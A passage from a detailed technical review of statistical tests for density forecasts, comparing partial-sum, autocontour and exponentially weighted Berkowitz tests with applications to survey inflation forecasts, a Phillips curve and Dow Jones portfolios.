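| Skewed shocks added in the last 40 periods | 78% / 78% | 63% / 68% | 72% / 79% |
| Skewed shocks added in the last 60 periods | 96% / 97% | 94% / 96% | 69% / 75% |

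In the second row, the switch comes four-fifths of the way through the evaluation period.

The first row shows that looking for change when there is none reduces power only slightly. At every strength of this fault they tried, the combined tests lost at most four percentage points compared with the full-sample tests. A test for change alone is useless against such forecasts, because their PITs have the same wrong distribution in every period.

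The gain from the combined tests is fairly small. When the forecasts failed in only the last 20 periods, the largest-value version detected the failure 27% of the time, compared with 21% for its full-sample counterpart. The test for change alone detected it 33% of the time, so an evaluator who suspects a recent change should look at that part of the combined statistic separately.

### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

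The survey asks forecasters for the probabilities that US inflation and output growth will fall in various ranges in the current year and the next. Rossi and Sekhposyan averaged these probabilities across forecasters and fitted a normal distribution to the averages each quarter. Their data for current-year inflation run from the last quarter of 1968 to the end of 2011. The other series begin in the third quarter of 1981, and the two next-year series end in 2010.

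The average version of the statistic is exactly the sum of a full-sample part and a change part. In the table below, an asterisk marks a rejection at the 5% level. The break dates come from the largest-value version.

| Forecast | Combined statistic | Full-sample part | Change part | Estimated break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 4.88* | 4.71* | 0.17* | 1979, second quarter |
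| Inflation, next year | 5.03* | 4.82* | 0.21* | 1995, fourth quarter |
| Output growth, current year | 0.95* | 0.88* | 0.07 | 1985, fourth quarter |
| Output growth, next year | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1998, fourth quarter |

The full-sample part accounts for over 90% of the statistic in each of the three rejections. The survey's distributions were therefore wrong on average, and a full-sample test was enough to show it. The separate test for change also shows that the fault in the inflation forecasts changed over time. The evidence of change is mixed for current-year output growth, because the largest-value version of that test rejects stability and the average version does not.

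Separate histograms for the periods before and after the break show that the current-year distributions for inflation were substantially better calibrated up to mid-1979. Afterwards they severely overestimated the risk of extreme outcomes. The histogram for the whole period shows that the forecasts were wrong, but not that they were better in the early years. The distributions for the following year improved instead, with a more accurate upper tail from 1996.

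The introduction to the February 2013 version of the article places the 1979 and 1985 breaks at the onset of the "Great Recession", but that recession began in 2007. A later section has "Great Moderation" instead, the long period of lower economic volatility that began around the mid-1980s. That fits the 1985 break, but 1979 is too early. The 1979 break matches a different event that the article also mentions: Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August of that year and began a campaign to bring inflation down.

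The 1985 date is also doubtful because it is the eighteenth of 122 quarters, which is about the earliest break a search can find when it leaves out the first 15% of the sample. The real change may have come earlier, or the search may have ended at its limit because there was no clear break. The separate test for change dates the break in output growth forecasts to early 2004 instead.

The 122 current-year forecasts of output growth also concern only 31 annual outcomes, because forecasters revise their distributions for the same calendar year every quarter. The tests allow for the resulting dependence, but the small number of outcomes still limits the evidence.

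### A separate stability test

An evaluator can also keep the Berkowitz test and add a test for change. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, did this for a large set of macroeconomic models. They applied Donald Andrews's test to the average PIT and the average squared PIT. The test computes a statistic at each of many possible break dates and compares the largest with a critical value that is higher to allow for the search. The average squared PIT is useful because it changes when only the variance of the scores changes, while the average PIT stays at 0.5.

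Signs of change were more common in forecasts one year ahead than in those one quarter ahead, and stronger for output growth than for inflation. One method, which weighted models by their estimated probability of being correct, produced fairly well-calibrated forecasts of output growth but failed the stability test at the one-year horizon. Rossi and Sekhposyan chose Andrews's test for simplicity, but they considered their 2013 test better because it covers the whole distribution and can allow for parameter error.

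### Autocontours

González-Rivera and Sun took a different approach that also checks whether PITs from different periods are independent. They plot each PIT against the PIT from k periods earlier. If the forecasts are correct, the points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. A smaller square in the bottom-left corner, with sides of length √α, should therefore contain a share α of the points. They call this smaller square a generalised autocontour.

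The square with α = 0.25 has sides of length 0.5, so a point falls inside when both outcomes were below their forecast medians. This should happen a quarter of the time. If forecasts are too high for a while, more points fall inside. Positive dependence also puts more points inside, even if half of all PITs are still below 0.5, because low PITs then tend to follow low PITs.

Let α̂ be the observed share of points in the square and n the number of points. The test statistic is

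z = √n(α̂ − α)/σ, where σ² = α(1 − α) + 2α^(3/2)(1 − √α).

The first part of σ² is the usual variance of a yes-or-no variable. The second part arises because each PIT belongs to two points, as the current value in one and the earlier value in the other. For α = 0.25 and 100 points, the standard error of the share is 5.6 percentage points, so a share of 36% would be about two standard errors above the expected 25%.

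González-Rivera and Sun use 13 squares, covering from 1% to 99% of the area. One version of their test combines all 13 squares at a single lag, and another combines several lags for a single square. To look for temporary failures, they calculate each statistic in every sliding window of the evaluation sample and take either the largest value or the average.

If K is small relative to M, the critical values depend only on the window's share of the sample and on how many squares or lags the statistic combines, so one table covers every forecasting model. When each window is half the sample and the statistic combines 13 squares, the 5% critical value for the largest statistic across windows is 30.9, compared with 22.4 for a single window fixed in advance. When K is larger, the evaluator simulates critical values from the estimated model to allow for parameter error.

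### How the autocontour tests performed

With these simulated critical values, the tests rarely rejected correct forecasts more often than the nominal rate, even in very small samples. In one design, González-Rivera and Sun simulated 1,000 samples of 24 forecasts each, with windows of eight. At a nominal 5% level, the tests that combined squares or lags rejected correct forecasts about 3–5% of the time. The largest-value tests for single squares rejected them too rarely, 1–4% of the time.

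The power experiments used M = 350, K = 300 and windows of 100, with a break one third of the way through the evaluation period. The table gives the rejection rates of the tests that combine all 13 squares, as ranges across lags of one to five periods.

| Break | Estimation | Largest value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept rises by half a standard deviation | Once, before the evaluation period | 96–97% | about 92% |
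| Intercept rises by half a standard deviation | Rolling window | 52–64% | 73–82% |
| Standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.8 | Once, before the evaluation period | 64–67% | 60–63% |
| Standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.8 | Rolling window | 31–41% | 32–43% |

Part of the drop under rolling estimation reflects better forecasts, since the estimates gradually adjust to the new parameters. Later breaks are harder to detect. For a change in the slope coefficients with rolling estimation, the average test had power of about 80% when the break came one-third of the way through the sample, 65% when it came halfway, and 55% when it came two-thirds of the way through.

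A test that uses a single square can miss a change in variance. With parameters estimated once, the largest-value test detected the rise in the standard deviation about 64% of the time with the 90% square but only 6–8% of the time with the 30% square. The sides of the 30% square end at 0.55, close to the median, and a change in variance hardly affects the share of PITs below that point. An evaluator therefore needs squares of several sizes.

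In these experiments the forecasts are correct at first and then wrong in one direction, so the results do not show how well the tests detect errors that cancel. Ignoring noise and parameter error, the two-restriction Berkowitz statistic would be about 34 for the change in the intercept and 11 for the change in the standard deviation when the model is never re-estimated. Both exceed the 5% critical value of 5.99, so a full-sample test could detect these breaks too.

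González-Rivera and Sun also ran their tests on the three types of fault that Rossi and Sekhposyan had simulated, and reported higher power than the partial-sum tests in every case. The advantage was clearest for skewed shocks in the last 20 of 100 periods. The largest-value autocontour test detected these 73% of the time and the average test 50%, compared with 27% and 29% for the partial-sum tests.

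The comparison for changes in the mean and standard deviation is less reliable. González-Rivera and Sun list a rejection rate of 16% for the largest-value partial-sum test when the parameters change by 50%, but Rossi and Sekhposyan reported 16% for a change of 25% and 66% for a change of 50%. The largest-value autocontour test detected the change 53% of the time. If that result is for a 50% change, the autocontour test was less powerful than the partial-sum test. If only the labels are wrong and the change was 25%, it was much more powerful.

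### Testing a Phillips curve

The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, and economists often use it to forecast inflation. González-Rivera and Sun tested a version for the United States that has normal errors and predicts the monthly change in the annual inflation rate from earlier changes and the previous month's unemployment rate. They estimated it on data from 1958 to 1987 and evaluated 289 monthly forecasts from January 1988 to January 2012, using windows of 200 months.

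The tests rejected the model. With the parameters estimated once, the p-values for the 13-square tests were at most 0.004 for the largest value and 0.025 for the average. The 99% square gave some of the strongest evidence against the model, which points to a problem with large changes in inflation.

The date of the failure is much less clear. González-Rivera and Sun place it in the years of the Great Moderation. But their plotted statistics exceed the critical values only from about the 60th window, which ended around July 2009, and peak in windows ending between November 2009 and January 2011. Earlier windows lay largely or entirely within the Great Moderation and did not lead to a rejection. The financial crisis of 2008 therefore seems a more likely cause, although windows of almost 17 years are too long to settle the question.

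They then let the economy switch at random between two states, each with its own parameters. A model in which every coefficient could switch passed the tests. Of six simpler versions, only one passed every test at the 5% level. It let the intercept, the effect of unemployment and the standard deviation of the errors differ between states. The estimated error variance was 0.20 in the recession state and 0.04 in the expansion state, so a model with a single variance would have produced forecast densities that were too narrow in recessions and too wide in expansions.

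The case for letting the effect of unemployment switch is weak. A simpler model in which only the intercept and standard deviation could switch had p-values of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the 13-square tests. Its only failures were in seven largest-value tests, five for the 1% square (one at each lag) and two for the 99% square, with p-values between 0.042 and 0.049. Each model had 130 tests of single squares at different lags, so seven p-values just below 0.05 could easily occur by chance.

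### Compared with the Berkowitz test

The three methods differ in what they treat as evidence against the forecasts and in what they reveal about a change.

| | Berkowitz test | Partial-sum tests | Autocontour tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity checked | Mean, variance and correlation of the scores over the whole sample | Share of PITs below each level, overall and on either side of each candidate date | Share of pairs of PITs in each square, window by window |
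| Dependence between PITs | Counts against the forecasts in the three-restriction version | Does not count against them | Counts against them |
| Critical values | Chi-squared table | Simulated for each application | Fixed table if K is small relative to M, otherwise simulated |
| Information about timing | None | An estimated break date | The window with the largest statistic |

Of the three, the partial-sum tests are the natural choice for overlapping multi-step forecasts, because they allow for dependent PITs, which such forecasts have even when they are correct. For the same reason, they cannot detect one-step forecasts whose only fault is dependent PITs. The autocontour tests and the three-restriction Berkowitz test can detect this fault.

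Neither new method gives a simple rule for how many forecasts an evaluator needs. The autocontour tests kept roughly the right size with 24 forecasts, but that is little evidence of their power. A window of eight forecasts can reveal only very large errors. The partial-sum tests had good power with 100 forecasts when the fault was large and lasted for 40 periods or more.

Both methods are designed to detect a wide range of faults, so they have less power against a simple change in variance. A Berkowitz statistic computed in sliding windows might detect such a change more often. For the 250 forecasts whose score variance went from 0.5 to 1.5, a window of 83 forecasts (a third of the sample) in the first half gives a statistic of 83 × (0.5 − 1 − ln 0.5) = 16.0. By the same large-sample approximation as before, the critical value for the largest statistic over windows of this size is about 12,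 so the test would usually reject these forecasts. It would still miss skewness and other faults that leave the mean and variance unchanged.

The break dates are only rough guides. A partial-sum test can reject forecasts that were equally wrong throughout and still produce a break date. An evaluator should therefore check the result of the test for change before treating the date as a real break. A large autocontour statistic could come from a failure anywhere in the window.

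Both methods are also designed for a completed sample. Their critical values account for a search over past dates, but not for rerunning the test whenever a new outcome arrives, which would create false alarms just as trying many windows does. Live monitoring needs tests designed for repeated use. The partial-sum tests also exclude break dates in the last 15% of the sample, which is the latest 75 trading days for a bank with 500 daily forecasts.

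## The exponentially weighted Berkowitz statistic, 2019

The partial-sum and autocontour tests replace the Berkowitz statistic with other measures and search the evaluation period for a failure. A simpler option is to keep the statistic and give recent forecasts more weight. Meade, Beasley and Adcock (2019) did this in *Quantitative portfolio selection* by discounting each term of the likelihood according to its age. The *European Journal of Operational Research* published the work in 2021.

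Meade and colleagues wanted to find share portfolios whose future returns would match their past record. Investors often choose the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk for a given expected return, but such portfolios tend to perform worse than estimated. Meade and colleagues therefore treated a portfolio's past returns as a density forecast of its next return, and used the Berkowitz test to check whether these forecasts had been accurate.

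Each forecast covered the next four weeks and used the empirical distribution of all overlapping four-week returns in the previous M weeks, with a normal approximation for outcomes beyond the range of past returns. In the main setting, M was 312 weeks (six years), and the test used K = 39 forecasts issued four weeks apart (three years). The outcomes did not overlap, so the scores of correct forecasts had no built-in correlation.

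With equal weights, a market crash counts fully in 39 successive tests and then drops out. Meade and colleagues wanted a statistic that would respond to a change when it happened and then gradually give it less weight.

### The weighted likelihood

Let z_j be the normal score of age j, so that z₀ is the newest score and z_{K−1} the oldest. Each score has a weight of γ^j, where the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. The weighted log-likelihood is

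L(μ, σ²) = −(1/W) Σ γ^j [½ ln(2πσ²) + (z_j − μ)²/(2σ²)],

where W = Σ γ^j is the total weight and both sums run from j = 0 to K − 1. The statistic is again twice the gap between the maximum of L and its value at μ = 0 and σ² = 1.

The closed form follows in the same way as for the unweighted test. Write w_j for γ^j/W, so that the weights add up to 1. L is then highest at the weighted mean and variance,

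μ̃ = Σ w_j z_j and σ̃² = Σ w_j (z_j − μ̃)²,

where it equals −½ ln(2π) − ½ ln σ̃² − ½. At μ = 0 and σ² = 1, it equals −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ̃² + σ̃²), because the weighted average of the squared scores is μ̃² + σ̃². Twice the difference is

μ̃² + σ̃² − 1 − ln σ̃².

This is the bracketed expression from the unweighted closed form, with weighted moments and without the leading factor K. Dividing by W makes the log-likelihood an average per observation, so when γ = 1 the statistic equals the ordinary Berkowitz statistic divided by K.

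The chi-squared table therefore does not apply directly. If an evaluator compared the weighted statistic with 5.99, forecasts with the right mean would fail for being too narrow only if the weighted variance of their scores was above 9, which would require forecast standard deviations about a third of the correct size.

The likelihood has no autocorrelation term, so testing whether one score helps to predict the next requires a separate test. The order of the scores now affects the result, but only because newer scores get more weight.

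### Half-life and effective sample size

Meade and colleagues chose γ = 0.94 for their investment strategy. At this value, a score loses half its weight after ln 0.5/ln 0.94 = 11.2 forecasts. If K = 39, the newest score has 6.6% of the total weight and the oldest has 0.6%, whereas equal weights would give each score 2.6%.

A weighted average is noisier than an equally weighted one from the same data. If the scores are independent with variance 1, the variance of μ̃ is Σ w_j². An ordinary average of n scores has a variance of 1/n, so the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of

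n_eff = 1/Σ w_j² = [(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)] × [(1 − γ^K)/(1 + γ^K)]

scores. This effective sample size is 27 for γ = 0.94 and K = 39.

Multiplying the weighted statistic by n_eff makes it roughly comparable to a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. For correct forecasts, n_eff × μ̃² behaves like a squared standard normal variable. The variance part of the statistic is close to (σ̃² − 1)²/2, and σ̃² has a variance of about 2/n_eff, so multiplying this part by n_eff also gives approximately a squared standard normal variable. With an effective sample size of 27, the rescaled statistic averages about 2.05 when the scores are independent and standard normal, compared with 2 for the chi-squared distribution.

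n_eff cannot exceed (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 32.3 for γ = 0.94, however long the record. An unweighted test will eventually detect any constant error in the mean or variance because its statistic grows with K, but the rescaled weighted statistic levels off. If the forecast standard deviation is always too small and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the limit is about 2.4, ignoring noise.

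### A worked example

As an illustration with invented scores, suppose that 34 of 39 scores have a mean square of 1 and the other five, which are consecutive and come from a turbulent period, have a mean square of 4. Suppose also that positive and negative scores balance, so the mean is 0 with or without weights.

With equal weights, the variance is (34 × 1 + 5 × 4)/39 = 1.385. The Berkowitz statistic is

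39 × (1.385 − 1 − ln 1.385) = 2.3,

wherever the five scores fall. The 20% critical value of the chi-squared distribution is 3.22, so the forecasts pass even at that strict level.

Now let γ = 0.94. If the five turbulent scores are the newest, they have 29.2% of the weight. The weighted variance is 1 + 3 × 0.292 = 1.877, and the rescaled statistic is

27 × (1.877 − 1 − ln 1.877) = 6.7.

If they are the oldest, they have only 3.6% of the weight, the weighted variance is 1.107, and the rescaled statistic is 0.14. The table also shows the positions in between.

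| Calm forecasts since the turbulent spell | Weight of the five turbulent scores | Weighted statistic × 27 | Unweighted statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 21.4% | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 15.7% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 8.5% | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 34 | 3.6% | 0.14 | 2.3 |

The weighted statistic falls below 3.22 after seven forecasts in calm markets, or 28 weeks in the setting of Meade and colleagues. The unweighted statistic does not change until the turbulent scores start to leave the sample. If the turbulent spell had been severe enough to cause a rejection, the unweighted test could have kept rejecting the forecasts for more than two years of calm markets.

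### Changes that the full-sample test missed

The weights also help in the earlier examples where the two-restriction test did not detect a change. The table gives the unweighted statistic and the weighted statistic multiplied by its effective sample size, for a test at the end of each sample. As before, the calculations leave out noise, and the 5% critical value is 5.99.

| Change in the scores | K | Unweighted | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.94 |
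|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.5, then 1.5 from halfway | 250 | 0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Mean +0.5, then −0.5 from halfway | 200 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| Variance 1, then 2 in the last 50 | 500 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

In the last row, γ = 0.98 gives almost as large a statistic as a test of the last 50 forecasts alone, which gave 15.3. Unlike that test, the weighted test does not require the evaluator to know when the change happened, but the evaluator does have to choose γ. A value of 0.94 is too low for the first example. It removes nearly all the weight from the period when the forecasts were too wide, but leaves an effective sample of only 32 for detecting that they are now too narrow.

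These gains depend on the fault being recent. If the variance had been 2 in the first 50 of the 500 forecasts and 1 afterwards, the unweighted statistic would still be 2.3, but the weighted one would be almost zero for γ = 0.94 or 0.98. The subsample tests are better for checking whether a model ever failed.

Errors can also still cancel out for a while after a change. In the first example, an evaluator who computed the statistic with γ = 0.94 just before the change would get about 6.2 and reject the forecasts as too wide. As scores with a variance of 1.5 arrive, the weighted variance rises from 0.5 towards 1.5 and reaches 1 after about 11 forecasts, one half-life. The statistic is then close to zero, so the forecasts would probably pass, although they were too wide before the change and have been too narrow since. A single pass soon after a rejection is therefore weak evidence that a model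 has recovered.

### Simulated critical values

Meade and colleagues did not rely on the chi-squared table even for the unweighted test. Their samples were small, and their forecasts came from overlapping returns in a rolling window. They simulated the critical values in four steps:

1. Generate a series of independent, identically distributed normal returns.
2. Build K forecasts from the previous M returns, as with real data, and convert the outcomes into normal scores.
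3. Calculate the statistic. Repeat the simulation 20,000 times and record the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles.
4. Do all of this five times and average the results.

The table shows the simulated 20% critical value of the unweighted statistic divided by the tabulated value of 3.22, for some of their combinations of M (in weeks) and K (in four-week forecasts).

| M | K = 26 | K = 39 | K = 52 | K = 78 | K = 104 |
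|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| 104 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 208 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 312 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 416 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ratio ranged from 0.56 to 1.54 across all the combinations they tried, and was usually below 1. If the statistic's whole distribution scales by the same ratio, a test using the tabulated value would reject correct forecasts about 6% of the time at a ratio of 0.56 and 35% at 1.54, instead of 20%. For M = 312 and K = 39, the rate would be about 16%.

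The two effects of rolling estimation probably explain this pattern. The average score stays close to zero, which lowers the statistic, but estimation error makes the scores vary too much, which raises it by an amount that grows with K. The second effect is strongest with M = 52 because a year contains only 13 separate four-week periods.

The ratios do not change smoothly. With M = 104, the ratio rises from 0.74 to 0.81 as K goes from 52 to 65, then falls to 0.78 at K = 78. Simulating the exact combination of M and K is therefore safer than interpolating.

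For the weighted statistic, Meade and colleagues repeated the simulation for each value of γ. The critical values allow for the weights, the small sample and the rolling window, so there is no need to multiply by an effective sample size. The 2019 paper does not list these values, so anyone using the test has to run the simulation.

The simulated returns also have constant volatility. Real volatility changes, and forecasts that weight six years of returns equally do not track it, so the test may reject them during an ordinary turbulent period. Such a rejection is correct, because the forecasts were wrong at the time, but it does not mean the market has changed permanently.

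### Power at the 20% level

Meade and colleagues set the significance level at 20% instead of the usual 5%. They wanted to identify portfolios with accurate forecasts, so accepting a bad forecast was a more serious mistake than rejecting a good one. A higher level makes the test harder to pass, but at 20% it also rejects one in five correct forecasts.

They measured the power of the unweighted test for M = 312 and K = 39. In each simulation, they multiplied the standard deviation of the outcomes by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the forecasts unchanged. At the 20% significance level, the test rejected the forecasts at least 60% of the time when the factor was below 0.8 or above 1.2. A portfolio that was 20% more volatile than forecast would therefore pass about 40% of the time.

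The paper has no matching power study of the weighted test. In its simulations, the outcomes had the wrong standard deviation throughout the evaluation period, so the results do not show how either version of the test responds to a change partway through.

The weighted test should be less powerful than the unweighted test against a fault that lasts the whole period, because it gives little weight to much of the relevant evidence. Under an approximation for independent normal scores, when the standard deviation is 20% too high, the unweighted test has a power of about 56% and the weighted test with γ = 0.94 has a power of about 47%. The weights help only if the older forecasts were better than the recent ones, or wrong in a different way.

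### Choosing the discount factor

A low γ lets the statistic react quickly, but it also increases the noise and therefore the critical value. The table below shows how these effects balance when K = 39 and the variance of the scores doubles after a long run of correct forecasts. The last two columns give the number of forecasts needed after the change for the rescaled statistic to exceed the chi-squared critical value, ignoring noise.

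| γ | Half-life | Effective sample size | Forecasts needed, 20% level | Forecasts needed, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 18 | 12 | never |
| 0.92 | 8.3 | 22 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.94 | 11.2 | 27 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.96 | 17.0 | 32 | 13 | 22 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 37 | 15 | 23 |
| 1.00 | none | 39 | 19 | 26 |

At the 20% level, γ = 0.94 shortens the delay from 19 forecasts to 12, or by 28 weeks when forecasts are four weeks apart. At the 5% level, it shortens the delay by only three forecasts. With γ = 0.90, the statistic never reaches 5.99 because the effective sample is too small for a variance of 2 to differ significantly from 1. Discounting is therefore more useful to an evaluator who can tolerate frequent false alarms.

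The best γ also depends on the size of the change. If the variance quadruples, the 20% test needs seven forecasts with equal weights, four with γ = 0.94 and three with γ = 0.90.

Evidence on a close relative of the weighted statistic comes from industrial quality control. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance*, describe a control chart that Zhang, Zou and Wang published in 2010. A control chart tracks a statistic as measurements arrive and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. For measurements x_t that should be standard normal, this chart updates a mean and a variance,

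u_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)u_{t−1} and v_t = λ(x_t − u_t)² + (1 − λ)v_{t−1},

and tracks u_t² + v_t − ln v_t − 1. This is the closed form of the weighted Berkowitz statistic, with λ in the role of 1 − γ.

Unlike the exponentially weighted Berkowitz statistic, the chart starts from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its variance also gives slightly less weight to the newest deviation. The chart's limit accounts for checking after every measurement, whereas the critical values of Meade and colleagues are for a single test.

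Parakulum and Li set the limits so that a stable process would cause a false alarm after about 500 measurements on average. They introduced a change after 50 measurements, ran 10,000 simulations of each case, and recorded the average number of further measurements before the alarm. The last column of the table gives the results for their own method, an adaptive CUSUM.

| Change | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.80 | Adaptive CUSUM |
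|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises to 0.25 | 85.0 | 99.0 | 124.9 | 162.4 | 101.3 |
| Mean rises to 1 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Mean rises to 2 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.1 | 166.5 | 228.7 | 265.9 | 281.7 | 198.6 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 44.4 | 31.4 |
| Standard deviation rises to 2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
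| Standard deviation falls to 0.9 | 162.7 | 227.1 | 303.1 | 427.5 | 249.5 |
| Standard deviation falls to 0.5 | 32.8 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 30.5 |

Small changes call for a longer memory than large ones, and the wrong choice can greatly delay the alarm. When the standard deviation falls to 0.9, the chart with γ = 0.80 takes 427.5 measurements to raise an alarm, hardly fewer than the 500 it takes when nothing has changed. When the standard deviation is 1.4, so that the variance has almost doubled, γ = 0.95 is the best of the four. The delay of 30 measurements is much longer than the 12 forecasts in the previous table, mainly because this chart raises false alarms much less often.

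The adaptive CUSUM doesn't require a choice of γ, because the data determine the length of its memory. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio between a changed normal distribution and the standard normal, and restarts from zero whenever the total would become negative. It estimates the changed mean and variance from the measurements since the last restart. Parakulum and Li run eight of these totals, one for each combination of a rise, a fall or no change in the mean and the variance, excluding the case where neither changes. They then use the probability integral transform to put the totals on a common scale.

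Parakulum and Li call their method free of tuning parameters, although it has fixed settings, including a smallest mean shift of 0.25. It has the shortest delay in only one row of the table, but its delays are closer to the best available than those of a chart with a badly chosen γ.

The value 0.94 is familiar from RiskMetrics, a risk-measurement system from the bank J.P. Morgan, which used it to estimate daily volatility. With this γ, the half-life is 11 observations, which is about two weeks of trading for daily data but about 45 weeks for forecasts four weeks apart.

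Meade and colleagues compared six values of γ from 0.90 to 1.00 and chose the one with the highest average return over the first 200 four-week periods. This is a reasonable criterion for an investor, but it does not show which γ best detects faulty forecasts. An evaluator should fix γ before looking at the test results. The simulated critical values apply to one γ at a time, so trying six values and keeping the strongest rejection would raise the false alarm rate above the stated 20%.

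## The weighted statistic applied to Dow Jones portfolios

Meade and colleagues applied both versions of the statistic to shares from the Dow Jones index, looking for portfolios whose past returns had accurately forecast later ones.

### Why efficient portfolios disappoint

A portfolio's expected return is the average return an investor predicts for it. Investors usually measure its risk by the standard deviation of its returns. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the combination of shares with the lowest risk for each level of expected return. These combinations form the efficient frontier.

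The calculation needs a mean and a variance for every share and a covariance for every pair, all of which investors estimate from past returns. For 30 shares, that makes 495 estimates. The calculation gives more weight to shares whose returns were high, or whose risk looked low, partly by luck, so efficient portfolios tend to earn less and fluctuate more than the estimates imply. A longer history reduces the estimation errors, but it may include years when the market behaved differently.

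Meade and colleagues therefore also considered portfolios inside the frontier, which have more risk than necessary for their expected return. Such a portfolio has a worse estimated trade-off between risk and return, but the estimates may be more reliable.

### A grid of 550 portfolios

The portfolios at each date covered 11 levels of expected return, from that of the lowest-risk portfolio to the highest available. Each level had 50 degrees of risk, from the efficient frontier up to the riskiest of 500 random portfolios with the same expected return. No stock could make up more than 33% of a portfolio, and short selling (betting on a fall in price) was not allowed. Many portfolios can have the same expected return and risk, so the one with the most even weights was chosen.

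The 550 grid positions stay the same over time, but the portfolio in each position changes as the estimates change. The test therefore evaluates a rule for choosing portfolios, such as "fourth return level, slightly riskier than the frontier", rather than a fixed list of shares.

With 312 weeks of history, each forecast distribution consisted of 309 overlapping four-week returns, calculated with the portfolio's current weights. Suppose the actual return is higher than L of them and lies a fraction f of the way from the L-th lowest to the next. Its PIT is then

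(L + ½ + f)/310.

For L = 100 and f = 0.5, the PIT is 0.326. A return below all 309 has a PIT of at most 1/620, which gives a normal score of −2.9 or lower. As the return falls further below them, the PIT shrinks in proportion to the tail of a normal distribution.

### The consistency region

Meade and colleagues call a portfolio consistent if the Berkowitz test, at the 20% level, does not reject its 39 forecasts from the previous three years. The consistent portfolios form the consistency region. To smooth the region's edge, Meade and colleagues average the test statistic over up to nine neighbouring degrees of risk.

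At this demanding level, with the simulated adjustment, the unweighted statistic must stay below about 2.9. At the 5% level, the limit would be about 5.3 if the same adjustment applies.

Forecasts can pass the test and still be wrong, especially about the average return. Ignoring noise, scores with a variance of 1 pass as long as their mean is within 0.27 of zero. For a portfolio with a four-week standard deviation of 5%, that allows an error of 1.35 percentage points every four weeks, or more than 17 points a year. The test is more informative about risk. If the mean is zero, it rejects scores with a standard deviation above 1.20 or below 0.81.

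### A simulated market that never changes

Meade and colleagues first tried the method on artificial returns drawn from a single multivariate normal distribution, with means and covariances taken from the Dow Jones shares. In this market, forecasts could fail only because of estimation error or chance. When each forecast used six years of past returns, the consistency region covered almost the whole grid.

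Shorter histories gave smaller regions of passing portfolios. As expected return increased, portfolios on the efficient frontier began to fail while riskier ones with the same expected return still passed. The highest of the 11 return levels at which any portfolio passed was the ninth with one year of returns, the seventh with two, the ninth with three and the seventh with four. Chance in the simulated data may explain why the improvement with longer histories was uneven.

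They also calculated how much riskier efficient portfolios should be after allowing for errors in the estimated means. The resulting frontier lay close to the edge of the consistency region. But even these corrected forecasts became less accurate at higher expected returns. Their average p-value in the Berkowitz test fell from 0.48 at the lowest return level to between 0.12 and 0.17 at the six highest, where the forecasts tended to overstate the mean and understate the standard deviation.

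### The Dow Jones shares

The real data were weekly returns on 30 large American companies from January 1988 to July 2015. After setting aside the first nine years for the initial forecasts and scores, Meade and colleagues had 243 evaluation dates, four weeks apart, from 23 December 1996 to 20 July 2015. Each forecast again used six years of past returns.

The region was now much smaller on many dates. They plotted it in detail for four of them, using the unweighted statistic.

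| Date | Highest return level with a consistent portfolio |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2004 | 7 of 11 |
| 20 October 2008 | 3 of 11 |
| 20 August 2012 | 7 of 11 |
| 20 July 2015 | None |

Over the whole period, the share of the 550 portfolios that passed varied from nearly all to none. It was a fifth or more in four spells, with long runs of dates between them when few or no portfolios passed. A 5% test produced larger regions but the same pattern.

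Some low-return portfolios passed the test on 20 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. At most two of the 39 scores could reflect events after the failure, so the result mostly describes the calmer years before it. An investor who relied on this result would have had little protection from the rest of the crisis.

The contrast with the simulated market is large, but it does not show how much of the variation comes from real change in the market. The portfolios all draw on the same 30 shares, so many of them pass or fail together, and successive evaluation dates share 38 of their 39 scores. The region would therefore grow and shrink over long periods even if the market never changed. The 243 dates contain only about seven separate three-year windows. Meade and colleagues did not track the region through many simulated histories of the same length, which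 would have been a fairer comparison.

Changing volatility is still the most likely explanation for much of the variation. The region tended to shrink sharply when the Dow Jones index had a larger weekly gain or loss than any in the previous three years.

### When an old shock leaves the window

The unweighted region also tended to grow when an extreme return became more than three years old and dropped out of the test. Meade and colleagues considered this undesirable because the market need not have changed at that moment.

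The Dow Jones exercise was repeated with the weighted statistic and γ = 0.94. After a change in volatility, the weighted region shrank at about the same point and rate as the unweighted one. It recovered earlier once the disturbance ended, as the unusual returns gradually lost weight.

A calculation with invented scores suggests why. Suppose a crash produces two successive scores of −3.5, and the other scores in the window have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, whether weighted or unweighted. As before, the weighted statistic is multiplied by its effective sample size of 27, and the chi-squared critical value at the 20% level is 3.22.

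| Time | Unweighted statistic | Weighted statistic × 27 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first crash score | 1.6 | 5.9 |
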